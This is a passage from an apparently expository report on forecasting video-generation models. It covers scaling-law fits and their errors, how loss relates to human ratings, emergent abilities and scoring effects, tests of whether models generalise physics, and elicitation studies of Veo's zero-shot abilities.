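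The untuned curve fit the measured losses almost as well as the tuned one, with a typical error of 0.0007 compared with 0.0005. A curve can therefore fit every measured point closely and still be a poor guide to a larger model.

*Chimera* (2026), a report on a new design for image and video models, also warns that a badly tuned large model can have a higher loss than a small one. Its engineers tuned a small model once, then used rules to adapt its settings to each part of a larger one. With this method, the best base learning rate stayed close to 0.001 across a 56-fold range of model sizes.

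### A worked example with driving videos

Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, used the whole procedure to plan a model with 9 billion parameters. The team, from valeo.ai, a car-parts supplier's research laboratory, had 5,500 hours of video from cars' front cameras. Their models receive the first frame of a 2.5-second clip, without any text, and generate the rest. They trained all their models from scratch, whereas Yin and colleagues started from pretrained weights, which Besnier and colleagues suspect may have biased the curve.

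They trained 72 models in 11 sizes on 10 million clips each, kept the best result for each size, and fitted this curve:

L(N) = 0.0596 + 0.1042 · N^(−0.2126)

where N is in millions of parameters. The largest of these models had 1,143 million, and the planned one 9,000 million:

- 1.1 billion: 0.0596 + 0.1042 · 1,143^(−0.2126) = 0.0596 + 0.0233 = 0.0829
- 9 billion: 0.0596 + 0.1042 · 9,000^(−0.2126) = 0.0596 + 0.0150 = 0.0746

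The larger model's total loss should therefore be 10% lower, and its reducible loss 36% lower. Reducible loss falls slowly as models grow, since halving it requires a model 26 times as large.

| Parameters | Loss from the curve | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 0.1149 | 0.1153 |
| 135 million | 0.0963 | 0.0967 |
| 447 million | 0.0881 | 0.0886 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.0829 | 0.0828 |
| 9 billion | 0.0746 | 0.0781 |

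The curve is within 0.0005 of the measured loss for the four models used to fit it, but off by 0.0035 for the one that wasn't. A second curve, which Besnier and colleagues fitted to computing power instead of model size, had predicted a loss of 0.0753. They compare this prediction with the measured loss and report an error of 3.6%.

Whether a 3.6% error is good depends on what one would have guessed without a curve. Someone who expected no improvement over the 1.1-billion model would have predicted a loss of 0.0828 and been off by 6.0%. The computing-power curve predicted an improvement of 0.0075, and the actual improvement was 0.0047, or 63% of that. On the size curve, the reducible loss fell by 20% instead of 36%. The 9-billion model had also trained for longer than planned, on 12 million clips instead of 10 million, which should have lowered its loss.

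Besnier and colleagues think the shortfall probably comes from the learning rate. Training became unstable at 9 billion parameters, so they cut the rate to a tenth of its value after 3.2 million clips, which departed from the training recipe used to fit the curve. This explanation fits what Yin and colleagues found, but a single run can't rule out that the curve flattens for larger models. A model with 3 or 4 billion parameters would have helped distinguish the two explanations, and the researchers regret not having one.

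A curve fitted afterwards to the 9-billion-parameter model's own training does not confirm the forecast, although the paper presents it as confirmation. The curve levels off at 0.0748, within 1% of the predicted 0.0753, but 0.0748 is the loss that this model would approach with endless training, while 0.0753 was the forecast for 10 million clips.

The large model was still worth training if the aim was a low loss. It reached about the loss at which the 1.1-billion-parameter model's curve flattens out, so the smaller model would have needed far more training to match it.

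### Where a curve stops applying

A scaling law holds only for the model design it describes. *Chimera* compares a new design with one built like Wan, using two models with 2 billion parameters each, trained on the same data. The Wan-style model needed 4.29 × 10²⁰ operations to reach a loss of 0.149, and the new one needed 6.27 × 10¹⁹. A forecaster with a perfect curve for the older design would therefore have overestimated the computing power required by a factor of 6.8. The new design's developers made the comparison and have an interest in the result, but new designs appear often enough that a forecaster should expect some such gain. The usual procedure worked well within the new design, where a formula based on 30 video runs predicted the final losses with a median error of 0.49%.

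Studies of different designs also disagree about how much larger a model should be when more computing power is available. With ten times as much computing power, the best model would be about 5 times as large according to Henighan and colleagues, 2.6 times according to Yin and colleagues, and 3.5 to 3.7 times according to *Chimera*. All three find that the loss follows a smooth curve, so a developer can forecast the loss well and still be unsure which model to build.

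The extrapolation also assumes that the data stay the same. Besnier and colleagues cut the training footage from 5,500 hours to 55 while keeping the length of training constant, so a model with 135 million parameters saw the same clips almost 200 times. Its loss rose from 0.0939 to 0.0980. They describe this effect as small, though the 0.0041 increase is almost as large as the reduction they got by going from 1.1 to 9 billion parameters. With only 5.5 hours of footage, the loss rose sharply. A developer that runs out of new video therefore can't rely on a curve fitted to runs in which every clip was new.

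Losses are comparable only between models that share a compressor, and *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) adds that models also define the loss differently. The irreducible losses of 0.4856 for Yin and colleagues, 0.124 for video in *Chimera* and 0.0596 for the driving videos therefore don't show that driving is the easiest to predict. A forecast question about loss would have to specify the compressor, the loss formula and the held-out videos.

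The published curves also come from small models and small frames. Yin and colleagues used 17 frames of 256 by 256 pixels and say that larger models and higher resolutions may need a new fit. *Abra* (2026), a scaling study of image models, notes that an earlier video study fitted its laws only to models of up to 250 million parameters. The driving clips had 25 frames of 320 by 416 pixels, whereas MAGI-2 produces 30 seconds of video at 1080p.

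The gap in computing power is just as wide. The video runs in *Chimera* used up to 9.5 × 10²⁰ operations. The scaling tests in *Movie Gen* (2024), Meta's report on a video model with 30 billion parameters, started at 10²², about ten times as much. Those tests covered only the first stage of training, in which the model learned from still images.

For most leading products, outsiders don't know the computing power, so they can't place the model on a curve. Besnier and colleagues write that proprietary training prevents this kind of analysis for Sora, Wan and LTX, although anyone can download versions of Wan and LTX. Yin and colleagues mention that Meta trained its model on 6,144 H100 chips, but calculating the computing power also requires knowing the training time and how fully the chips were used.

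### Loss and what people see

Yin and colleagues used loss as a substitute for video quality, which is what customers judge, because there was no standard measure of quality. They cite *Movie Gen* as support, based on four comparisons. Meta's engineers saved their model at several points in its training, while the validation loss fell smoothly, and asked people to compare clips from an earlier and a later version. The table shows the net win rate, the percentage of times the later version won minus the percentage of times it lost.

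| Training steps, earlier and later | Overall quality | Frame consistency | Natural motion | Match with the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,200 and 15,600 | +16.0 | +9.0 | +7.7 | +5.7 |
| 15,600 and 19,200 | +13.7 | −0.7 | +5.7 | +3.3 |
| 26,400 and 37,000 | +0.4 | −4.3 | −2.0 | +3.1 |
| 54,000 and 59,000 | +6.3 | −1.3 | +3.0 | +8.0 |

The later version won on both overall quality and match to the text in all four comparisons, though its win on quality was narrow in the third. Consistency between frames improved once, then slipped slightly in the other three. The engineers conclude that the loss can stand in for human ratings during development. That is reasonable for choosing between two saved versions of the same model, but four comparisons from one training run are too few to convert a predicted loss into a predicted win rate.

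Post-training, the further training that turns the basic model into a product, complicates the conversion. After fine-tuning on selected high-quality videos, Meta's model had a net win rate of 34.7 points over the version without fine-tuning. This gain is more than twice the largest in the table, and a curve for the basic training doesn't include it. In a separate test with a smaller model, flow matching, the training objective described earlier for Wan, beat an older diffusion objective by 16.5 points. Comparing the losses would not have shown which objective was better, because the two define loss differently.

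The driving study shows a similar pattern with Fréchet Video Distance, which Besnier and colleagues calculated with two feature networks. When they increased the model's size from 1.1 to 9 billion parameters, the distance improved from 89.5 to 75.9 with one network but worsened from 33.9 to 37.2 with the other. They then trained both models further to follow a given path. This lowered the smaller model's distances to 49.3 and 32.9, better than the larger model's distances before the extra training. Part of the gain may come from the choice of clips, because both the extra training and the test gave more weight to rare manoeuvres.

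In *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) show how far loss and correctness can diverge on a task with exact answers. They trained models on simulated videos of a 2×2×2 Rubik's cube. Every clip starts with a solved cube and a list of nine turns. The camera shows only three faces, so the model has to track colours that go out of sight and come back. Software checks all twelve visible squares after each turn.

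The validation loss again roughly followed a power law. But after 1.5 million training videos, a model with a billion parameters got only 3.67% of the checked frames right, while one with 70 million got 41.00% right despite its higher loss. With much more training, the large model reached 83.7%. Within each model, a lower loss usually went with more correct frames, so the loss tracked a single model's progress fairly well but was a poor way to compare models of different sizes. The loss doesn't test whether a model can continue correctly from its own mistakes, because these models saw the real earlier frames when their loss was measured but only their own frames when generating a clip. Success on a single task can also rise abruptly while the loss falls smoothly.

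A developer could connect loss to win rate more directly by giving every small model used to fit the curve the same post-training, then running the same preference test on all of them. The results would give a second curve, predicting win rate from loss, which the developer could extend and check as with the first. This would cost far more than measuring the loss, and none of these video studies did it.

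## From lower loss to new abilities

A developer can forecast a planned model's loss closely and still not know whether the model will show a breaking glass realistically. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, described this problem mainly for language models. They make four claims:

- General performance improves smoothly. With more computing power, data and parameters in the right proportions, the loss falls predictably, and average performance over many tasks tends to rise with it.
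- Particular abilities can appear abruptly as models grow.
- Inputs are open-ended. Nobody may know that a model can do something until someone happens to ask for it.
- Outputs are open-ended. Even with a given model and topic, it is hard to predict or control what the model will generate.

Their clearest example of an abrupt gain is arithmetic in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in several sizes. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on four-option exam questions, little better than guessing, while the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%.

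Such jumps can happen while the loss falls smoothly because one task contributes so little to the average. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. Suppose one training clip in 10,000 shows breaking glass, these clips are about as hard as the rest, and a new model halves its error on them. The average error then falls by 0.005%. The best loss forecast described in the previous section was off by 0.03%, six times as much, so we could not have told even from that forecast whether clips of breaking glass would improve.

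*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays near chance up to some model size, then rises well above it. The paper collects dozens of examples, including one that shows how easily people misread a failure. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meanings, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. But Google's PaLM, which had a broadly similar design, beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

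### How all-or-nothing scoring creates jumps

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a sum counts as right only when every digit is right, a model that misses one digit scores the same as one that produces nonsense. When models got credit for each correct digit, addition scores rose gradually with model size, according to Quanta Magazine (2024).

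The effect is at least as strong for video, because a long clip gives a model many chances to make a mistake. Suppose a clip passes only if no object changes shape at any point, and each second succeeds independently with probability p. For a clip of n seconds,

P(whole clip passes) = pⁿ

| Success in each second | 5-second clip | 20-second clip | 60-second clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 1% | almost never |
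| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 55% |

If these are three generations of a model, the success rate per second rises by less than a quarter from the oldest to the newest, but the pass rate for 20-second clips rises from 1% to 82%. Someone who tests only one-minute clips would find the ability missing in the oldest generation, barely present in the next and common in the newest. With five-second clips, they would have seen it in the oldest generation too.

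Small tests make the jump look sharper. If a model passes about 1% of the time, a researcher who makes 20 clips has a 79% chance of seeing no successes and might report that the model lacks the ability.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a cut-off can produce a jump even without a series of steps. Suppose viewers notice when a chair's outline drifts by more than 9%, and the drift averages 12% in one model, 10% in the next and 8% in a third. Suppose also that each model's drift varies from clip to clip along a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Viewers will then accept 0.1% of the first model's clips, 16% of the second's and 84% of the third's.

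A forecaster can often avoid being surprised by measuring the drift or the success rate per second, extrapolating that, and only then calculating the pass rate. But the calculation goes wrong if the errors aren't independent, as in a side experiment from the Rubik's cube study by Guo and colleagues. They trained small transformers to predict the cube's colours directly, without video, over 20 turns. The step-by-step version had the visible colours right after the last turn in 94.0% of cases. If every turn had that success rate independently, only 29% of the sequences would be right from beginning to end, but 92.8% were.

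This is because once a model gets the cube wrong, it rarely gets it right again, so nearly all the sequences that end correctly were correct throughout. The p in the formula therefore has to be the chance that the model gets the next stretch right, given that everything before it was right. For these sequences, that chance was about 99.6% per turn.

### Sudden gains that scoring doesn't explain

Wei and colleagues had already raised the scoring problem. On six tasks, they found that loss improved in small models even while scores stayed close to chance. But they considered scoring an incomplete explanation, partly because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, which don't require a model to get every digit of a long answer right. The improvement in loss also didn't indicate the model size at which scores would start to rise.

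*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence. It compares models by loss instead of size, because a small model with good training can outperform a much larger one. The researchers trained more than 30 language models on the same mixture of text and tested them on twelve sets of questions. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, performance stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved.

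Du and colleagues rescored the two sets of exam questions by the probability that the model gave to the right answer, which can rise gradually. That probability also stayed flat until the loss fell to 2.2. Another gradual measure, the Brier score, did improve before that point, but they argue that this need not mean the models were getting better at the task. So right-or-wrong marking alone doesn't explain the threshold, although the threshold is sharper on some measures than on others.

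With a known threshold, a developer could forecast a model's loss and predict which abilities to expect. But no one can know where the threshold is until someone has trained a model past it. It also isn't clear that the method works for video. In the cube study, the larger model had a lower loss but did worse than the smaller one. It also got a smaller share of the individual squares right, so the scoring didn't cause the result.

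The loss can fall suddenly when a model learns only one task. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten problems with exact answers, such as adding binary numbers or searching a graph. On six of them, the loss hardly moved over a wide range of computing power and then dropped steeply. The researchers also examined the networks' internal activity and found that, in the addition task, the networks had begun to represent the carried digit while the loss was still nearly flat. When they erased this representation from a trained network, its loss rose from less than a billionth to 0.03, while erasing a random direction in its internal activity made almost no difference.

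This suggests a way to predict an ability: check whether a network already contains the parts it needs. The researchers knew which parts to look for from the standard method of addition, but nobody has such a list for depicting breaking glass. The experiment may also help explain why the overall loss of a large model looks smooth. If thousands of skills each improve suddenly but at different times, their average loss falls steadily.

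Chance also affects when an ability appears. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared language models in five sizes, with ten training runs per size that differed only in their random starting weights. One task was to continue a repeated string of numbers. The probability of the right number stayed near zero for much of training, then jumped between one saved version and the next, at a point that varied from run to run. Larger models learned the task earlier on average. All ten runs learned it at each of the two largest sizes, but some runs at smaller sizes never did.

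In each case, the leap coincided with a change in attention, the part of the network that determines which earlier text the model draws on. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the leap, that version could also do most of the task. The saved versions were mostly 1,000 training steps apart, so the change may have been quick rather than instantaneous. The models were also tiny by today's standards. Still, the score here did not rise gradually, even though it was a probability and could have done so.

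If large video models behave the same way, a forecast for a single training run has to be a probability. A developer that trains its largest model once might, for example, have a 70% chance of getting an ability. The model that customers receive will either have the ability or lack it, even though an average over ten such runs would show a smooth curve.

Even where the underlying quantity is smooth, the score may be hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tracked individual multiple-choice questions across five families of language models. They measured the probability that a model assigned to the right answer out of everything it could write. On one science test, this probability was strongly correlated with computing power (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions.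 When they instead measured the right answer's share of the probability among the listed options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that strong. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 2% to 4%, but raises that of a tempting wrong answer from 1% to 5%. The model now chooses the wrong answer, even though it gives the right one a higher probability than before. To predict this, a forecaster would have needed a second curve for the wrong option. Video models don't usually pick from a list, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But it is consistent with the "mirage" paper, which Schaeffer also led. Together, they suggest that a gradual measure can remove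 the jump from a graph without making the score that people care about easy to predict.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all of the reported jumps. Researchers can check individual cases with a test from *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026). They fit a curve to a gradual measure using only models smaller than the size at which the jump appears, predict the size at which the pass rate should rise sharply, and compare that with the actual results. The jump came from the choice of measure if the prediction is right, but not if the gradual measure itself jumps.

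Abilities can also change when model size stays the same. Guo and colleagues trained three versions of their video model on the same million videos. Each had about 95 million parameters, and they differed only in the number and width of their layers. The deepest and narrowest version got every visible square right in 3.7% of the checked frames, compared with 37.2% for the shallowest and widest.

Training the model to predict the colours of the squares along with the video had a similar effect. It raised the accuracy of a model with 20 million parameters from 31.1% to 67.3%. An ordinary video model needed 550 million parameters and 30 times as much computing power to match that. A forecaster who plotted accuracy against size alone would miss gains like these. They may be as common in commercial models as gains from scale, since developers rarely change only one thing.

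### Can a video model learn the laws of physics?

The most disputed ability is physical understanding. When OpenAI presented Sora in February 2024, it called scaling video models "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". The web page for *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, a study by researchers mostly from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, quotes this as the claim to test.

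In a paper of the same name, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) reason that a model has learned a law only if its predictions hold in situations it hasn't seen. Nobody can check this with a commercial model, whose training videos are secret. They therefore trained their own diffusion models from scratch on simulated videos of simple shapes, so they knew exactly what each model had seen, and tested them under three conditions:

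- familiar: new clips with speeds and sizes from the range used in training
- recombined: known objects in arrangements that the training videos didn't contain
- unfamiliar: speeds or sizes outside the training range

The familiar and unfamiliar conditions used simulated videos of a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a thrown ball falling. The models received the first three frames and generated the rest. Software measured the balls' speed in the generated clip and compared it with the correct speed. The training sets had 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos, and the models had 22 to 310 million parameters.

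Under familiar conditions, scale worked almost perfectly. For the rolling ball, the average error fell from 0.022 with the smallest model and the least data to 0.012 with the largest model and the most data. That is close to the 0.010 measured for real simulator videos, which have some error because the software reads positions from pixels. Under unfamiliar conditions, the largest model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as high. The medium-sized model's error was 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as its training data grew a hundredfold, with no clear trend. An even larger model, with 456 million parameters, did no better.

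The recombined scenes were more complicated. Each contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and sticks, which fell and collided. The researchers kept ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing. People then judged which generated videos were physically implausible.

| Parameters | Combinations in training | Implausible, known combinations | Implausible, new combinations |
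|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 90 million | 60 | 3% | 24% |

Both variety and model size helped a lot. Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for more combinations rather than just more footage. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully separate the two, because the set with 60 combinations also had ten times as many different videos as the set with six. Testing only on familiar scenes is not enough, because the table's figures for known combinations would not have revealed the failures on new ones.

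### Imitating the closest example

Kang and colleagues attribute the failures to case matching, meaning that the models imitated the most similar training videos instead of working out a general rule. In one experiment, they trained a model only on fast balls, some moving left and some moving right, and then showed it a slow ball moving right. Sometimes the ball reversed direction after the given frames. This violates the laws of motion, but the model may have matched the slow ball to a training video of a ball moving left.

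They also tested which features a model uses to find a match. After training on red balls and blue squares, the model turned a blue ball into a blue square and a red square into a red ball. This happened in all 1,400 tests, so colour took priority over shape. They then compared other pairs of features and ranked them colour, size, velocity, shape, from highest priority to lowest. The ranking of colour above size is less certain, because the project page describes the changes in size in that comparison as slight. The researchers suggest that the low priority of shape could explain why commercial models have trouble keeping an object's shape consistent.

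Models can still fill gaps between training examples. When the researchers left out all speeds between 1.25 and 3.75, a ball that started at one of those speeds drifted towards a speed in the training videos. With a narrower gap, the model usually kept the speed right. For collisions, the error was small when training examples surrounded the missing combination of speeds, and large when the combination fell outside the range of the training examples.

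### Does the result apply to commercial models?

The experiment is convincing about the models that Kang and colleagues trained, but there is good reason to hesitate before applying it to commercial models. The larger version of Wan has about 30 times as many parameters as their largest model. The difference in training videos matters even more. Videos of balls rolling at a limited range of speeds don't show that the same rule holds outside that range, whereas the footage used to train commercial models covers a much wider range, from snails to racing cars.

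An optimist can therefore accept the numbers and still defend OpenAI's claim. If the training footage is varied enough, almost everything users ask for lies between known cases or recombines them, and the models improved with scale in both kinds of case. The survey *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise presents video generation as a direct and comprehensive way to build a model of the world. On this view, as long as the video shows the glass falling correctly, it doesn't matter whether the network contains Newton's laws.

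The cube study supports the optimists' view of recombination. Its rules allow about 46 billion sequences of nine turns, and the training videos covered at most 0.02% of them. None of the 100 test sequences had appeared in training, yet the best model got most of the checked frames right. It can't have done this by copying whole videos, so it must have learned something reusable about turns. But every test had nine turns, like the training videos, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle sequences of other lengths.

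Sceptics can point to commercial models that succeed on a common scene but fail on a rare variation. Gao and colleagues found that Seedance 2.5 handled melting ice well but failed when there was a stone in the ice. The water level should stay the same when plain ice melts, but fall when the ice was carrying a stone. A model that imitates the ordinary case would fail in this way, though a single task can't rule out other causes.

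*PhysRVG* (2026), a study of rolling and colliding objects, documents other errors that look like imitation. In clips from competing models, a person appeared in a scene that should have had none, and dominoes passed through each other. The researchers attributed this to training footage dominated by people. They reduced such errors with reinforcement learning, further training that rewards a model for good results. They also found that models continuing a video generally follow physics better than those starting from a single image, probably because a video shows how things are already moving. The developers ran the comparison themselves and used one seed.

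*World Models* (2026), another survey, sides mostly with the sceptics. It concludes that current models learn regularities, such as that objects usually fall, but do not enforce physical laws. The sceptics' best argument is that people need a simulator most for events nobody has filmed, such as a new kind of crash or a robot's first attempt at a task, and more ordinary footage does little to help models simulate those events. The survey leaves open whether a model can ever learn enough from watching video or must also act and see the consequences.

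The optimists are probably right about most entertainment, because scripts mostly recombine familiar things. But for engineering and safety tests, Kang and colleagues' result is a good reason not to assume the next, larger model will be reliable outside its training conditions.

A glass falling off a kitchen table should therefore look better in a larger model whichever side is right. A more informative test would be a glass falling off a table on the Moon, which should take about two and a half times as long to land as on Earth. A model that imitates the closest example may let it drop at the usual speed. The prompt must not mention that the glass falls slowly, because it would then be unclear whether the model had followed the physics or just the text, as *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out about a falling apple.

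## Finding abilities that nobody trained or tested for

The glass on the Moon can reveal something about a model only because someone thought of the test. Companies sell text-to-video models for making clips, so few people ask one to outline the objects in a photograph or find the way through a maze. Elicitation is the search for the prompts, settings and number of attempts that bring out what a model can do. For abilities outside the advertised use, it has four steps:

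1. Choose a problem that the model wasn't built for, preferably one with a solution that software can check.
2. Turn it into a starting image and an instruction, and vary both.
3. Generate several clips for each version, with different seeds.
4. Find out whether the video model solved the problem or the prompt rewriter did.

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with two of their own company's models, Veo 2 and Veo 3, in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. They published the results in September 2025, nine months after Google announced Veo 2 and four months after it announced Veo 3.

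### What 18,384 videos showed

The researchers generated 18,384 eight-second videos. For a broad survey, they tested Veo 3 on 62 tasks, made 12 videos for each, and judged the videos themselves. The other 17,640 videos, from both models, covered seven tasks that they measured more carefully.

In the survey, Veo 3 sharpened a blurred photograph in all 12 clips but sorted numbered bubbles in only one. Objects fell properly in half of the clips set on Earth and half of those set on the Moon. But when the researchers asked for a falling glass, it landed without breaking and then rose upright. Some successes also depended on a lenient definition of success. Someone used a tool to get a walnut out of an aquarium in 11 of 12 clips, but something passed through the glass wall in all but one.

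The seven measured tasks gave these results:

- Edge detection: Veo 3 scored 0.77 with the best of ten attempts, compared with 0.90 for specialised software.
- Segmentation, which means covering each object in its own colour: the overlap with the correct areas was 0.74, about the same as for Google's image model Nano Banana (0.73).
- Lining up all the animals in a picture: Veo 3 got the number right within ten attempts for up to 93% of the pictures, and Veo 2 did about as well as guessing.
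- Editing an image: Veo 3 preserved details well, but tended to add camera movement or animate people.
- Mazes of 5 by 5 cells: Veo 2 solved 14% within ten attempts and Veo 3 solved 78%.
- Completing a symmetrical pattern: Veo 3 did much better than Veo 2.
- Visual analogies, such as "A is to B as C is to what?": Veo 3 handled changes of colour and size, but both models scored below chance on reflections and rotations.

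The animal result is less impressive than it looks. The pictures show one to nine animals, so ten random guesses would include the right number 69% of the time (1 − (8/9)¹⁰).

The analogies have only three possible answers, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in ten attempts 98% of the time. The researchers therefore used the most common answer from the ten attempts. For reflections and rotations, this made the results worse because the models kept making the same mistake. Veo 3 usually turned or mirrored the object along the wrong axis, while Veo 2 just copied it.

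### Converting ten attempts into one

The maze percentages are values of pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If every attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and therefore p = 1 − (1 − pass@k)^(1/k). For the two models,

- Veo 2: 1 − 0.86^(1/10) = 1.5%
- Veo 3: 1 − 0.22^(1/10) = 14%

On these assumptions, the success rate would rise by about 12 percentage points for a user who makes one clip and by 64 for a researcher who makes ten.

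The paper plots the single-attempt rates for these mazes but doesn't give the numbers. In the survey, Veo 3 solved one other maze, with a mouse and a piece of cheese, in 2 of 12 clips (17%). This is close to the calculated 14%, but one maze can't confirm an average over 50 mazes.

Veo 3's true average success rate on a single attempt is probably higher than 14%, because some mazes are harder than others. Suppose it solved 39 of the 50 mazes 40% of the time and never solved the other 11. Its pass@10 would still be 78%, but its single-attempt rate would be 31%. An average of 14% is the lowest one would expect from a pass@10 of 78%, because any variation in difficulty raises the average.

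Success rates can differ widely between mazes of the same size. *Video Models Reason Early* (Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky, 2026) tested open models on mazes in which an elf has to reach a gift without falling into a lake. On 6-by-6 grids, the success rate was 27.5% when the gift was in the far corner and 84.2% when its position was random. On 10-by-10 grids, the rates were 0% and 41.2%. The length of the path mattered, but the number of lakes made almost no difference.

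Wiedemer and colleagues take the gap between one attempt and ten as a sign that more attempts will continue to help. That doesn't follow from the gap alone, since pass@k can never fall as k rises. If a quarter of the mazes were impossible for a model, it could never solve more than 75% of them, however many attempts it made.

A high pass@10 is also useful only to someone who can recognise the right clip. A majority vote removes that need if the right answer is the most common one. In *Thinking with Video*, Tong, Mou and colleagues (2025) had Sora 2 mark the answer to a geometric puzzle and took the option marked in most frames as the clip's answer. Sora 2 was right 68% of the time with one clip and 90% with a vote over five. Answers taken from the same clips' soundtracks were right only 12% of the time, with or without a vote.

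### How much the prompt matters

Wiedemer and colleagues wrote ten prompts for the symmetry task to test the effect of wording. Each picture had a coloured pattern on the left half of a grid, and Veo 3 had to mirror it on the right. Twenty-five of the patterns were recognisable shapes, such as letters, and 25 were random. The table shows how often a single attempt got every cell right.

| Prompt, in summary | Shapes | Random patterns |
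|---|---|---|
| Reflect the pattern instantly, and leave the existing part alone | 48% | 68% |
| Reflect the pattern | 28% | 40% |
| Fill in the cells one by one | 32% | 12% |
| Complete the pattern in a smooth, realistic animation | 12% | 4% |
| Show a pixel artist drawing a symmetrical pattern | 8% | 20% |

The best and worst prompts differ by 40 percentage points on the shapes and 64 on the random patterns. The top figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best prompt using the same pictures they report results for, but luck with 25 pictures can't explain gaps this large.

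Someone who tried only the fourth prompt on ten random patterns would have a 66% chance of seeing no successes. With the first prompt, ten failures in a row would be almost impossible.

Veo tends to keep things moving after finishing a task, which can ruin the solution. Asking for a spinning colour wheel in a corner gives it something else to move, so the rest of the picture is more likely to stay still. Segmentation also worked better on a green background than on a white one (0.74 versus 0.66), perhaps because green screens are common in video production.

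The style of the starting image also affects results. In *VGI-Bench*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) redrew some realistic test pictures as line art with the same layout. This changed the ranking of the models, and open models were especially sensitive to the change. A model that fails on a drawing of a maze may still be able to drive a toy car through a photographed one.

### Checking who solved the problem

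Google's service used a language model to rewrite prompts before passing them to Veo 3, and Wiedemer and colleagues tested the two as one system. They acknowledge that the language model probably solved some tasks, such as the 4-by-4 sudokus that Veo 3 completed in two thirds of the clips. To check whether a language model could also solve the robot navigation, maze and symmetry tasks, they gave the pictures to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could not solve them reliably.

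The check makes it less likely that the rewriter solved the mazes, but doesn't rule it out. Gemini did better than Veo 3 on the small mazes when it received them as text characters, so it could plan a route and mainly had trouble reading the picture. A later language model might read the picture well.

By November 2026, language models could do much more with such pictures. In *Solve Vision with Code*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same starting images and instructions that video models receive in a test of visual puzzles. The language models wrote programs that drew the solution as a video, and the best one scored 92.3 out of 100, compared with 67.0 for the best video model. They could use software tools for up to 30 minutes per puzzle, which a prompt rewriter normally can't. Still, a check from 2025 is weak evidence about a service with a newer rewriter.

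The clearest way to test whether an ability comes from the video model or from its prompt rewriter is to switch the rewriter off. Tong and colleagues found that Sora 2 gave the right answer in its soundtrack to 98.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, but rarely wrote out a fully correct solution on screen. They could turn the rewriter off in Alibaba's Wan 2.5, and when they did, the model's score on text problems fell to almost zero. They suspect that Sora 2's mathematical ability also came from its rewriter.

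For visual puzzles, the rewriter seems to matter less. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026) trained a rewriter for Wan 2.2 and left the video model unchanged. Rewarding the rewriter for correct solutions, among other things, raised the score on one reasoning test from 40.3 to 44.5. He et al. went further and wrote the whole solution into the prompt. Some models improved, but even with the solution supplied, they often failed to show the steps correctly.

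A forecaster cares whether the rewriter or the video model solved the sudoku, because a company can replace the rewriter overnight, while a better video model needs a long training run.

### Is a test score a lower bound?

Wiedemer and colleagues argue that their scores are a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do, because nobody has tried every version of each task with every prompt. A maze, for example, can be a drawing, a video game or a photograph. They count any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, and a rate close to 100% as a sign that it can do the task reliably. They conclude from the improvement between Veo 2 and Veo 3 that video models will become general tools for machine vision, as language models did for text.

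A month later, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, were more sceptical about the same model. Their benchmark, MME-CoF, covers 12 kinds of reasoning, from counting objects to reading medical images. Five experts chose the problems and wrote prompts that describe the task without hinting at the answer. Veo 3 made six clips for each prompt, and the researchers rated the results as good, moderate or bad.

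Veo 3 could find a handbag in a scene, but not a tiny object, even with a hint about where it was. It could follow a short path with few branches, but nearly always failed on long routes with many turns. It also had difficulty with depth and with folding flat shapes into solid ones. Guo, Chen and colleagues conclude that video models are "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own, though they might be useful alongside other models.

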